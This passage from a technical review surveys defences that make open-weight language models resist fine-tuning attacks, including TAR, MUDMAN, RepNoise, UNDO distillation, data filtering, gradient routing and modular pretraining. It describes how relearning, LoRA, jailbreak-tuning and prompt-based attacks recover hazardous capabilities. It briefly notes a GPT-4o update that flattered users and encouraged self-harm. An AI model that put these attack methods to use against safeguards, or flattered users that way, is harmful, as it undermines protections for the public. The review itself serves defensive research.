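Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), starts with an ordinary safeguard. For hazardous knowledge, they used Random Mapping, which pushes the activations for each token in a forget text towards a random vector assigned to that token. Ordinary training on the retain set preserves other abilities. Random Mapping alone lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks raised it to 61.6% on average.

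The second stage trains the safeguarded model against simulated attacks:

$$\min_\theta\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

Here $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$ is the set of simulated attacks, $a(\theta)$ is the model that attack $a$ produces, and $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attack has failed. There are two levels because computing $a(\theta)$ requires a training run of its own. For biology, TAR repeats these steps 750 times:

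1. It fine-tunes a copy of the current model for 64 steps, either on biology texts or on retained texts followed by biology texts.
2. At intervals along the run, it computes the gradient of $L_{\text{TR}}$ on biology texts that the simulated attacker didn't train on. Each of these points counts as a shorter attack, which saves running many attacks of different lengths.
3. It averages these gradients, adds the gradient of the retain loss, and uses the result to update the original weights. It then discards the copy.

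The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ affected how long the simulated attacker's loss stayed high. MLAC uses the attacker's own loss with the sign reversed. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried a version of this, the model learned to make the attacker's loss very high at the start of the run, but the loss soon fell. When they instead maximised the entropy of the attacked model's predictions, the loss stayed high throughout the run. Entropy is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over all possible tokens.

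Calculating the outer gradient exactly would be very expensive. If $\theta'=a(\theta)$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{TR}}(\theta')=\Big(\frac{\partial\theta'}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\theta'}L_{\text{TR}}(\theta').$$

The first factor describes how a small change in the starting weights would alter the result of all 64 training steps, so it depends on the Hessian at each step. TAR uses the *first-order approximation*, which replaces this factor with the identity matrix. TAR therefore computes an ordinary gradient on the attacked copy and applies it unchanged to the original weights.

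The retain loss protects utility by combining the usual cross-entropy on retained texts with a penalty for any change in the activations on those texts from their values after the first stage.

### One outer step on a toy loss

The earlier example with one stiff and one soft direction shows why rehearsal could produce a more durable edit. Suppose the curvatures of the forget loss are again 100 and 1, and an edit has moved the weights by 0.2 along each direction. The simulated attacker takes ten gradient descent steps with a learning rate of 0.005. For simplicity, the outer loss is the negative of the forget loss, as in MLAC, and the outer learning rate is 0.1.

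| | Stiff direction | Soft direction |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement before the simulated attack | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Displacement after it | 0.0002 | 0.190 |
| Slope of the forget loss before the attack | 20 | 0.2 |
| Slope after it | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Outer update without rehearsal | 2.0 | 0.020 |
| Outer update with rehearsal | 0.002 | 0.019 |
| The same update with the exact gradient | 0.000002 | 0.018 |

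Without rehearsal, the update is 100 times as long in the stiff direction as in the soft one. With rehearsal, it is about ten times as long in the soft direction as in the stiff one, because the attacker has already undone the stiff part of the edit and little slope remains there. The exact gradient would also favour the soft direction, and more strongly than the first-order approximation does.

Suppose the retain loss has a curvature of 0.05 in both directions and the same weight as the outer loss. Its slope is 0.01 at the original displacement, so it shortens each update by 0.001. After the full step, the displacements are about 0.201 and 0.218.

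The example also shows that a short simulated attack can make a weak edit look durable. Ten steps of attack remove only about 10% of the loss that the soft displacement added, but 460 steps would remove 99% of it.

### MUDMAN: avoiding damage instead of repairing it

Sondej and colleagues suggest another reason why rehearsal helps. Ordinary unlearning may switch off the parts of a network responsible for a capability before erasing them. Gradients then no longer reach those parts, so unlearning stalls. Fine-tuning a copy reactivates them, so the next gradient can reach them again. This remains a hypothesis, since the researchers didn't trace those parts.

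Their method, MUDMAN, trains one simulated attacker over many steps and periodically replaces it with a fresh copy of the main model. Updates to the attacker and the main model alternate in a single loop. At each pass, MUDMAN computes an unlearning gradient $g_u$ on the attacker and divides it by its total length. This normalisation keeps the updates from shrinking late in the process. MUDMAN then applies the sign filter described earlier, called *disruption masking*:

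$$g_i=\begin{cases}g_{u,i}&\text{if }\operatorname{sign}(g_{u,i})=\operatorname{sign}(g_{r,i}),\\0&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $g_r$ is a running average of the retain gradients. For example, if the normalised unlearning gradient for two weights is $(0.6,-0.8)$ and the retain gradient is $(0.1,0.3)$, only the first weight changes. Changing the second would make the model worse on retained text. TAR would allow both changes and rely on the retain loss to repair the damage.

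Sondej and colleagues state that MUDMAN outperforms TAR by 40%, but they don't tie the figure to one metric. They measured the forget loss after relearning and the accuracy on WMDP's biology questions after retraining on biology texts. Their version of TAR also left out the initial safeguard and ran in a single loop, so the 40% isn't a comparison with TAR as published.

Disruption masking accounted for most of the gain. Normalisation also helped, raising the loss on Python code after relearning from 4.80 to 8.51 in a model with 14 million parameters. Rehearsal itself helped less consistently, and not at all when the target was a tendency towards cruelty instead of a skill or a body of knowledge.

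The test attacks used plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate on the same kind of data as the forget set, much like the simulated attacker. Sondej and colleagues also tried LoRA attacks but dropped them because the results varied too much to compare methods. Their experiments therefore show little about how well MUDMAN would resist an attacker unlike the one simulated in training.

### Fitting the rehearsed opponent

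Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against a wider range of attacks. Their revised paper reports that accuracy on the biology questions averaged 35.2% for TAR after 26 attacks, compared with 64.9% for RMU. Most of the attacks ran for 500 steps, far more than the 64 simulated during TAR's training, so the protection extended beyond the length of the simulated runs. It also lasted longer when they increased the simulated runs from 8 steps to 64.

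But the protection depended heavily on which attacks TAR simulated during training. All the simulated attacks for biology trained every weight, using AdamW, the same batch size and one of two learning rates. The finished model was less resistant to attacks that used LoRA or some other learning rates. An early version also failed against attacks that trained on forget and retained texts in separate phases. Adding similar attacks to the simulations lowered accuracy after these attacks from 58.7% to 29.7%, and average accuracy over all 26 attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%.

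Tamirisa and colleagues take this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them. But developers can do this only until they release the model, after which an attacker can look for an attack that the training did not simulate.

### Re-testing the durability claims

The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and reported an average over 28 attacks. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) used the original code to rerun three of these attacks on the published biology model. They ran each attack five times, shuffling the training examples differently each time. The TAR paper had reported accuracy near chance after two of the attacks and about 45% after the third. In the new runs, the highest accuracy for each attack was above 60%, close to the model's accuracy before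 unlearning.

Changing the training software or the learning-rate schedule made the attacks succeed more consistently without noticeably more computing. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone also restored much of the lost accuracy, so Qi and colleagues concluded that much of the hazardous knowledge was probably still in the weights.

Qi and colleagues also found a likely reason for the uneven results. In the attacks that TAR sometimes resisted, the gradients were extremely large during the first few steps, and the loss jumped. These large updates may have damaged the model before it could relearn anything. When they kept the early updates small, the loss fell smoothly and the attack worked every time. The model could still relearn the capability, but the initial instability had hidden this. Unlike SpecDef, TAR isn't designed to keep training unstable across a chosen range of learning rates.

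Tamirisa and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper that a software fault had replaced their chosen random seeds with a default seed. As a result, the test attacks went through their training data in orders that the simulated attacks had also used during training. After correcting the fault, they confirmed that results varied after 1,000 steps but found that resistance was consistent for 500. They revised the abstract to claim resistance to "hundreds of steps".

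The narrower claim doesn't conflict directly with the re-tests, which ran for 1,000 steps. It fits less well with the result from Rosati and colleagues, who brought a published TAR model to 60% in roughly 66 steps. They trained it on multiple-choice questions from WMDP, which TAR's simulated attacks had not included.

Qi and colleagues also criticised averaging the results across attacks. Of the original 28 attacks, 20 were variations on fine-tuning with a single dataset. Only two used LoRA, so the average gave little weight to a method that largely defeated the defence.

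In the image classifiers that Siddiqui and colleagues studied, TAR added no resistance to any of three initial safeguards, one of which was adding random noise to the weights. They had adapted TAR from its original design for language models, so the failure may be better evidence of how well TAR transfers to other settings than of its effect on Llama.

RepNoise, a related defence from 2024, changes a model's internal representations without simulating an attack. It raises the loss on harmful texts and pushes the activations they produce at each layer towards random noise, while ordinary training preserves performance on other texts. Its developers reported that a protected Llama-2-7B-Chat model still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. They acknowledged that high learning rates could break the defence.

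Qi and colleagues found that RepNoise could also fail at the learning rates used in the original tests. They shuffled the training data and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful model from the five runs was nearly as harmful as an unprotected model after the same fine-tuning. They also found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely restored the model's tendency to answer harmful questions. About 75% of the original test questions were in the data used to train the defence, so the original test was a weak check of how well RepNoise worked on new questions.

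An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) raised the success rate of harmful requests to protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96% without fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise argues that tests of tamper resistance should cover changes to prompts and internal activations.

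### Computing costs and damage to fluency

TAR runs 750 outer steps with 64 attack steps in each, for a total of 48,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning, almost 100 times as many as a single 500-step attack. Tamirisa and colleagues used eight 80 GB A100 GPUs, and they expect larger models to require further efficiency improvements. MUDMAN needs less compute because it has no inner loop and edits only some of the weights. Sondej and colleagues ran 300 trials of unlearning and relearning on a one-billion-parameter model in about 20 hours on one GPU, or roughly four minutes per trial.

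TAR also lowered accuracy on retained MMLU subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity versions. Giving the simulated attacks less weight reduced this drop but weakened the protection. In the biology version, reducing $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ from 4 to 1 raised accuracy on the retained subjects from 54.7% to 62.5%, while accuracy on the hazardous questions after attacks rose from 35.2% to 39.9%.

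MMLU understates the damage because it only requires choosing from listed answers. Qi and colleagues also tested the biology models on tasks that require longer responses. The revised model in the table is a retrained version that Tamirisa and colleagues released after finding forget-set material in their retain data.

| Test | Original Llama | First TAR model | Revised TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
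| MMLU | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School arithmetic | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Programming | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Perplexity of answers to harmless biology questions | 3.8 | 5.0 | 16.4 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |

The perplexity scores came from another language model, GPT-2, and a higher score suggests less fluent writing. The revised model often gave nonsensical answers even to questions such as "What is microbiology?" The revision did fix a different problem in the first model, which scored near chance on WMDP's biology questions in the standard format but above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama's chat format and read its full answers. Both TAR models also answered harmful requests more often than the original Llama model did, perhaps because the extra training had weakened Llama's tendency to refuse.

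Harmless fine-tuning still worked in at least one case. Training the biology-protected model on economics texts raised its accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%, but on hazardous biology questions only from 28.1% to 30.1%. However, Tamirisa and colleagues warn users to keep forget-set material out of their training data. When an attack failed to recover the hazardous knowledge, it usually left the model with low accuracy on the retained subjects too, so some of TAR's low scores after attacks may come from general damage to the model.

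## Rebuilding the model or never teaching the capability

The defences described so far keep the original model's weights and try to make the capability harder to recover. A developer can instead train a new network on the outputs of a suppressed one and discard the old weights, or remove the relevant text before training so that the capability never forms. Both methods take far more compute than an edit, but relearning should then take about as long as it would for an oracle model.

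### Copying the behaviour into new weights

*Distillation* trains one network, the student, to reproduce the predictions of another, the teacher. When Lee and colleagues trained students to match an oracle, the student that started from random weights relearned Korean about as fast as the oracle did. But a developer who had an oracle would release it instead of distilling it, so they replaced the oracle with a model in which an ordinary unlearning method had suppressed the capability. They called this procedure *Unlearn-and-Distill*. The student has the same architecture as the teacher but starts from random weights, and it trains on ordinary pretraining text to match the teacher's predictions.

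The student learns only from the teacher's predicted probabilities. If the teacher contains structure for multiplication that no longer affects its predictions, the training does not copy that structure to the student. But the student can learn any skill that still shows in the teacher's predictions.

Lee and colleagues tried three kinds of teacher on the Korean and arithmetic tasks, made with gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt. MaxEnt trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on forget texts. Distillation slowed relearning with all three kinds of teacher, and some students relearned almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

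The gain was smallest for RMU in arithmetic, where the teacher was poor. After unlearning, the RMU teacher got 62% of additions and subtractions right and 6.8% of multiplications and divisions. The MaxEnt teacher scored 80% and 1.3%. Lee and colleagues suggest that distillation can achieve less when the teacher is worse at retaining the first pair of skills while losing the second. This is plausible, since a student that copies a teacher with some multiplication left will learn some multiplication. But the two teachers were also unlearned with different methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

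Compared with filtering, unlearning followed by distillation mainly reduces the amount of data that needs labels. Filtering requires a developer to classify every document. Here, the unlearning step used labelled examples amounting to less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, and the distillation step used unlabelled text.

### UNDO: damaging the weights before repairing them

Training a student from random weights can cost about as much as training the original model. Lee and colleagues' second method, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), lets a developer spend less and accept less protection. It has three steps:

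1. Suppress the capability with an ordinary unlearning method. The result is the teacher.
2. Make a copy of the teacher and damage all its weights.
3. Train the damaged copy to match the teacher's predictions, until it recovers at least 95% of the teacher's performance on retained tasks or has gone through the pretraining data once.

The damage in the second step follows the formula

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N,$$

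where $N$ is a set of random weights like those a new network starts with. The constant $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old weights to give up, and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, each weight shrinks to 40% of its value and gains noise 6% as large as a random starting weight. A weight of 0.05 paired with a random value of −0.02 becomes $0.4\times0.05-0.06\times0.02=0.0188$. At $\alpha=0$ nothing changes, and at $\alpha=\beta=1$ the student starts from scratch, as in Unlearn-and-Distill.

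Lee and colleagues scored robustness on a scale where 0 is the suppressed model without distillation and 1 is a model trained on filtered data. Raising $\alpha$ increased both robustness and the number of steps needed to repair the student. For Korean, the relationship was roughly linear, and even $\alpha=0.2$ gave a noticeable benefit. For arithmetic, useful protection began at about $\alpha=0.55$.

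The noise scale mattered much less, and shrinking the weights without adding noise could also work. Shrunken weights keep their relative sizes, so random noise can't explain the capability's removal in that case. The damage probably disables the whole network, and distillation then rebuilds only what still appears in the teacher's predictions.

Lee and colleagues report that UNDO, at its strongest setting, matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the compute, measured in training steps. But each distillation step also runs the teacher, which adds about a third to the arithmetic of an ordinary training step. If the steps process equal amounts of text, UNDO uses about 80–107% of the arithmetic of retraining, so most of the saving in compute disappears, though it still needs fewer labels.

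In the Korean and arithmetic tests, UNDO resisted relearning better than SAM and RepNoise at every attack strength tested, up to 500 steps. The results on WMDP are less clear. Lee and colleagues took Gemma-2-2B, suppressed its biology or cybersecurity knowledge with MaxEnt or RMU, shrank the weights by a quarter and added no noise. They then tried to restore the knowledge in seven ways, varying the data, question format and learning rate. UNDO slowed relearning in all four combinations of subject and method, but it lowered MMLU accuracy by 4.88% on average. Other methods achieved a similar balance between robustness and utility.

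Lee and colleagues blame this result on the short repair. They distilled on an amount of text equal to 0.015% of Gemma's pretraining data, a far smaller share than they used for their own small models. A developer with the original data and more computing power could test this explanation. Many developers already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and suppressing the capability in the teacher first would add little to their costs.

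### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the more direct approach of never showing the model the material. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from a large collection of web pages. The last 50 billion, used in what they call the annealing stage, contained a higher proportion of scientific papers and worked questions.

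Their filter has two stages. The first flags any document that contains at least two of 6,178 specialist terms, which a language model extracted from the papers in WMDP's biology forget set. In a test that included web pages, this stage caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but 56% of the documents it flagged were false alarms. The second stage is a small classifier that reads the flagged documents and lets the harmless ones through.

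The strong version of the filter drops every flagged document without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in the annealing stage. The weak version uses the classifier in the annealing stage only, where it removed 4.96% of the documents. Even with the classifier in both stages, filtering added less than 1% to training compute.

A model can answer many of WMDP's biology questions without knowing the biology. Picking the longest option gives 46% accuracy, and three other language models all guessed the right answer to 405 of the 1,273 questions from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used two stricter tests. The first keeps only the remaining 868 questions. The second, called *cloze*, presents each option separately after the question and counts the one to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. Random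 guessing gives 25% on both.

| Model | Strict multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The filtered models score at about chance on the cloze test but above chance on multiple choice, perhaps because some guessable questions remain. The unfiltered model is also weak, because O'Brien and colleagues stopped adding training data once it had passed 50% on the full set of questions. Its score is therefore not far above what guessing would give.

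For the relearning attack, they fine-tuned each model for two passes through the papers in the forget set, a total of 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They ran the attack four times, twice on all the weights and twice with LoRA. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by *circuit breaking*, a method that disrupts a finished model's activations on hazardous text. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged but quickly undid circuit breaking.

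Teaching the model false information, rather than just leaving it ignorant, didn't help. O'Brien and colleagues had another language model rewrite the hazardous papers with errors and mixed these versions into the training data for the annealing stage. This slightly slowed relearning on multiple-choice questions, but it often raised the trained model's score on other tests. They suspect that the false papers still familiarised the model with the subject and helped it guess.

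Filtering also seems to work better for removing facts than for removing tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues attacked two 1.7-billion-parameter models that other researchers had trained, one with toxic and harmful text and one without it. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into answering harmful requests, and examples in the prompt could more easily steer it into bad behavior. Their explanation is that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, whereas a willingness to comply doesn't depend on any particular document.

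### Why another test needed only 126 steps

Rosati and colleagues got a very different result when they attacked the strongly filtered model. At a learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$, the model reached 60% on WMDP's biology questions after 126 steps on average. At $10^{-5}$, it had reached only 47.6% when the run ended at 510 steps, but with much larger batches it passed 60% at that rate too, in around 200 steps.

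Both teams used the same released model, but almost everything else about the tests was different:

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Rosati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | Scientific papers, 305 million tokens | 1,020 WMDP biology questions with answers |
| Learning rate | $2\times10^{-5}$ | $10^{-5}$ and $3\times10^{-5}$ |
| Batch | 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens | 6 questions |
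| Test | 868 strict questions; cloze | 255 other questions from the full set |
| Measure of success | Recovery curves, no pass mark | 60% accuracy |
| Filtered model before the attack | 35.4%; 24.4% | 40.8% |

The pass mark makes the second test harder, so it doesn't explain the gap. The unfiltered model scored only 52.8% on the full set of questions before any attack. A filtered model that reaches 60% has therefore done more than recover what the filter removed. It did this after seeing at most 756 questions (126 batches of six), less than one pass through the training set, which is hard to explain as relearning the whole subject.

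Learning rate is also an unlikely explanation, since the rate in the long attack was between the two rates used in the short one. Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtered pretraining may leave the model with noisy gradients on harmful data, because larger batches made the attack work at the lower rate. But each batch in the long attack contained up to 33,000 tokens, far more than six short questions, so noise from small batches probably wasn't what limited the long attack.

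The type of data is a more likely explanation. A model trained on questions and answers learns how to pick an option and sees facts in the form the test uses. The training and test questions also come from the same benchmark, so some probably overlap in content. Papers contain much more information, but little of any one paper is relevant to a given question.

Guessing could account for much of the rise. Suppose fine-tuning taught the filtered model only to answer all 405 guessable questions correctly. If it still got about 35% of the rest right, it would score between 55% and 56% overall, close to but below the 60% pass mark. With 255 test questions, chance alone moves a score by about three points either way, and stopping at the first check above 60% makes a lucky pass more likely. Some of the other 868 questions may be guessable too, since the strict test removed only those that all three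 models had guessed.

O'Brien and colleagues checked whether practice with multiple choice could make up for the filtering. They trained the weakly filtered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents from other subjects, and its score on the strict questions rose by only two points. This makes it unlikely that the model was just unused to the format. The result doesn't rule out shortcuts specific to WMDP, such as picking long answers because they tend to be correct, since the model never practised on WMDP's own questions and the strict test excludes many of the guessable ones.

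The two teams' scores may also not be comparable. Rosati and colleagues measured 48.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, whereas O'Brien and colleagues measured 72.4% for the version trained to follow instructions. Instruction training may not explain such a large difference, so how the questions were asked or scored probably matters too. If it does, part of any gain during fine-tuning may come from the model adapting to the test's format or scoring.

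These results can't settle the disagreement. It would help to give the question-trained model the cloze test and to put the unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model through the same short attack. If the question-trained model's cloze score stayed near chance, the 126 steps would mostly have taught test-taking. If it rose to the unfiltered model's 36%, the filter would have removed much less than the long attack suggests. For now, the finding of resistance to 10,000 steps applies to attackers who train on papers, and attackers who use other kinds of data might need fewer steps.

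Even in the short attack, the filtered model took more steps to relearn the capability than every unlearned model that Rosati and colleagues tested at the two learning rates. At the higher rate, it took almost twice as many steps as TAR, the slowest of them. The comparison is rough because the unlearned models were versions of Llama, which was pretrained for much longer and started with more biology knowledge.

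### What filtering costs to undo

Other studies of filtering also give very different figures for its advantage over unlearning. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed medical knowledge from models and then fine-tuned them on medical papers until they matched an unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, this fine-tuning took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU. The ratio rose to 3 when the filter kept the documents but excluded medical tokens from the training loss, and to 13 when it removed those tokens altogether. Document filtering may be less effective because models learn much of their medical knowledge from scattered sentences in documents about other subjects, which a document filter leaves in.

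In the same study, the fine-tuning needed to recover the capability, as a fraction of pretraining compute, fell as models got larger. It fell faster with RMU than with filtering, so filtering's advantage grew with model size.

Filtering gives little protection when the missing data are easy to get and training on them is cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) examined models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting those proteins but not others. Fine-tuning on the missing protein families restored almost all the lost performance. The compute required grew with the size of the model, but a single run cost only about $50.

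The 10,000-step attack on the 6.9-billion-parameter models ran for about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, which would cost about $170 at $5 per GPU-hour. The contract for all the pretraining in that project was worth $476,000. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms and that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to obtain, and point out that the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. The attack used a dataset that someone else had already assembled, so it doesn't test how much of an obstacle getting data would be.

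Adding gradient ascent to data filtering can make a capability harder to relearn than filtering alone does. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on a filtered corpus and interleaved the ordinary training with steps of gradient ascent on medicine, the unwanted subject. They counted how many tokens of medical papers a model needed before it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. A one-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as many tokens as one trained with filtering alone.

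Gradient ascent is among the easiest edits to undo when a developer applies it to a finished model, so the timing appears to matter a lot. Stronger suppression also made the models somewhat worse at predicting the text they were meant to keep, although larger models had a better trade-off. Since the extra protection exceeds an oracle's, it can't come only from a lack of knowledge.

### Confining a capability to removable weights

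If a filter misses some of the unwanted documents, the model trains on them like any others, and the knowledge can end up anywhere in the network. *Gradient routing* instead keeps the unwanted data in training but directs what the model learns from it into a reserved set of weights, which the developer later deletes.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called *selective gradient masking* (SGTM). It reserves some of the attention heads and MLP units in every layer for the unwanted subject, then treats each training example according to its label:

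| Label | Weights used for the prediction | Weights that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted subject | All | Reserved weights only |
| Ordinary text | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| Uncertain | All | All |

Training on ordinary text without the reserved weights prepares the model for their deletion. An earlier version of gradient routing blocked the gradient as it passed back through the activations, which also distorted the updates to other weights. SGTM calculates the whole gradient normally and then discards the part for the protected weights.

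The method tolerates labelling mistakes because unlabelled examples of the unwanted subject still mainly change the reserved weights. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring the gradients. Once those weights hold most of the model's knowledge of a subject, further examples tend to add knowledge there too.

They tested this by training a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted skill. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP units in each layer for Spanish, and deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled. Filtering became much less effective when it missed even a small share of the Spanish stories, while SGTM lost its effect more slowly. SGTM made the model slightly worse at English than filtering did. Less of the unlabelled Spanish leaked into the ordinary weights as model size increased from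 8 to 64 million parameters, but these are all very small models.

In a more realistic test, they removed knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. The table shows how many tokens of biology text the model then needed to match an unrestricted model on that subject.

| Method | Tokens needed to relearn biology |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Filter: biology articles | 85 million |
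| Filter: biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science articles | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

SGTM was as resistant to relearning as the wider filter and kept more of the neighbouring knowledge that the filter removes. It needed about 6% more compute to reach the same level on general knowledge.

### One training run for several models

Some developers may want to remove a capability for most users and keep it for a few, such as vaccine researchers. With filtering, each combination of capabilities requires its own training run. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, avoid this by adding a small MLP module to each layer for every restricted subject. Their method is called GRAM. If $E_1$ is the main MLP block in a layer and $E_2,\dots,E_N$ are the modules, the layer's output is

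$$h_{\text{out}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if part $i$ is switched on and 0 if it is off. The main block is always on. Text about virology switches on the virology module and trains it, and setting that $m_i$ to 0 afterwards removes most of what the module learned to do.

In their main experiment, Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and 160 million tokens about virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When they switched modules off, the model behaved much like one trained on filtered data, even though half of the batches on restricted subjects had also updated the shared weights. The similarity held for models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The method needed one training run instead of five, which took about a fifth of the compute.

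They measure performance as the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. In an earlier test on children's stories, topics scored 0.95 on average with their modules on, against 0.96 for separate filtered models. One removed topic, stories about a deadline, still scored 0.61 with GRAM and 0.65 with filtering. A model evidently learns most of what it needs to write about deadlines from other stories. How little a filtered or modular model can know about a subject therefore depends on how distinct that subject is from the rest of the training data.

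To test relearning, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned models on about half a million tokens from each removed subject, a small budget chosen to represent a limited attacker. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, and much better than unlearning applied after training. The researchers expect more data to partly restore the removed knowledge, even in filtered models. The attack on the 6.9-billion-parameter models used about 600 times as many tokens, and GRAM's resistance to an attack of that size is unknown.

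The modules also have to stay private. A developer who releases open weights would need to delete the restricted modules first, because anyone who has them can switch them on.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to an existing *mixture-of-experts* model, which has many alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The method trains new experts on hazardous text and the original ones on general text, and prevents general text from reaching the new experts. This is meant to make hazardous knowledge in the original experts decay from lack of use, so that deleting the new experts removes most of what is left. But the attention layers, embeddings and shared experts stay frozen, so anything they learned about the hazardous subject during pretraining remains in the model. In this respect the method is closer to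 an edit than to filtering.

### Ignorant models can still read

A model with no knowledge of a subject can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues measured this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a paper in the WMDP forget set. They asked each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models and the unfiltered one both did well.

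Distillation and confinement are both designed to preserve general skills such as reading a passage and drawing conclusions from it. A model with those skills can answer a question when given a passage that contains the answer, so an attacker who has papers containing that information may not need to fine-tune the model.

Circuit breaking does better here because it disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text, whatever its source. Filtered models with added circuit breaking mostly failed to use the abstracts and resisted prompts containing worked examples better than models with filtering alone. But fine-tuning weakens circuit breaking. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstracts, every combination of defences failed.

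How much this helps an attacker depends on the task. Someone who can find the right paper can also read it, so O'Brien and colleagues expect a model that only looks up published facts to add little. That argument is weaker if the model can combine many papers or explain them to someone who lacks the training to follow them, but the test didn't measure either ability. If the model runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer could benefit from its ability to read by training it without the hazardous material and connecting it to a restricted library only when a trusted user is logged in.

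## What tests on open-weight models show

A developer can control access to a restricted capability only while the model runs on the developer's own servers. Anyone who downloads the weights can switch off the content filters and run the model where nobody monitors it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. Outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o, which ran on OpenAI's servers, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

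After an open release, users can simply switch off any safeguard that isn't in the weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the remaining risk depends largely on whether the safeguards in the weights survive further training. Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, and the safety organisation Concordia AI produced the framework jointly.

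### Refusal and ignorance in released models

Most chat models refuse harmful requests but still contain the information needed to answer many of them. Training a model to stop refusing makes that information accessible without adding any, so it doesn't help with subjects the model never learned.

Larger models have learned more, so removing their refusals exposes more capability. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them grows with model size. They recommend that developers estimate this gap before deciding how large a model to train.

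### TamperBench

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, tested how well refusals survive in 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each with up to eight billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to be more robust, including one protected by TAR and one by circuit breaking.

The tests used nine kinds of tampering. Two fine-tuned the model on harmless data, one with LoRA and one without, to imitate a developer who weakens the safeguards by accident. Six fine-tuned it on harmful data: one updated all the weights, one used LoRA, one used several languages, and three used forms of "jailbreak-tuning", which combines harmful examples with prompts designed to get around refusals. The ninth altered the model's internal activations as it ran, without changing the weights.

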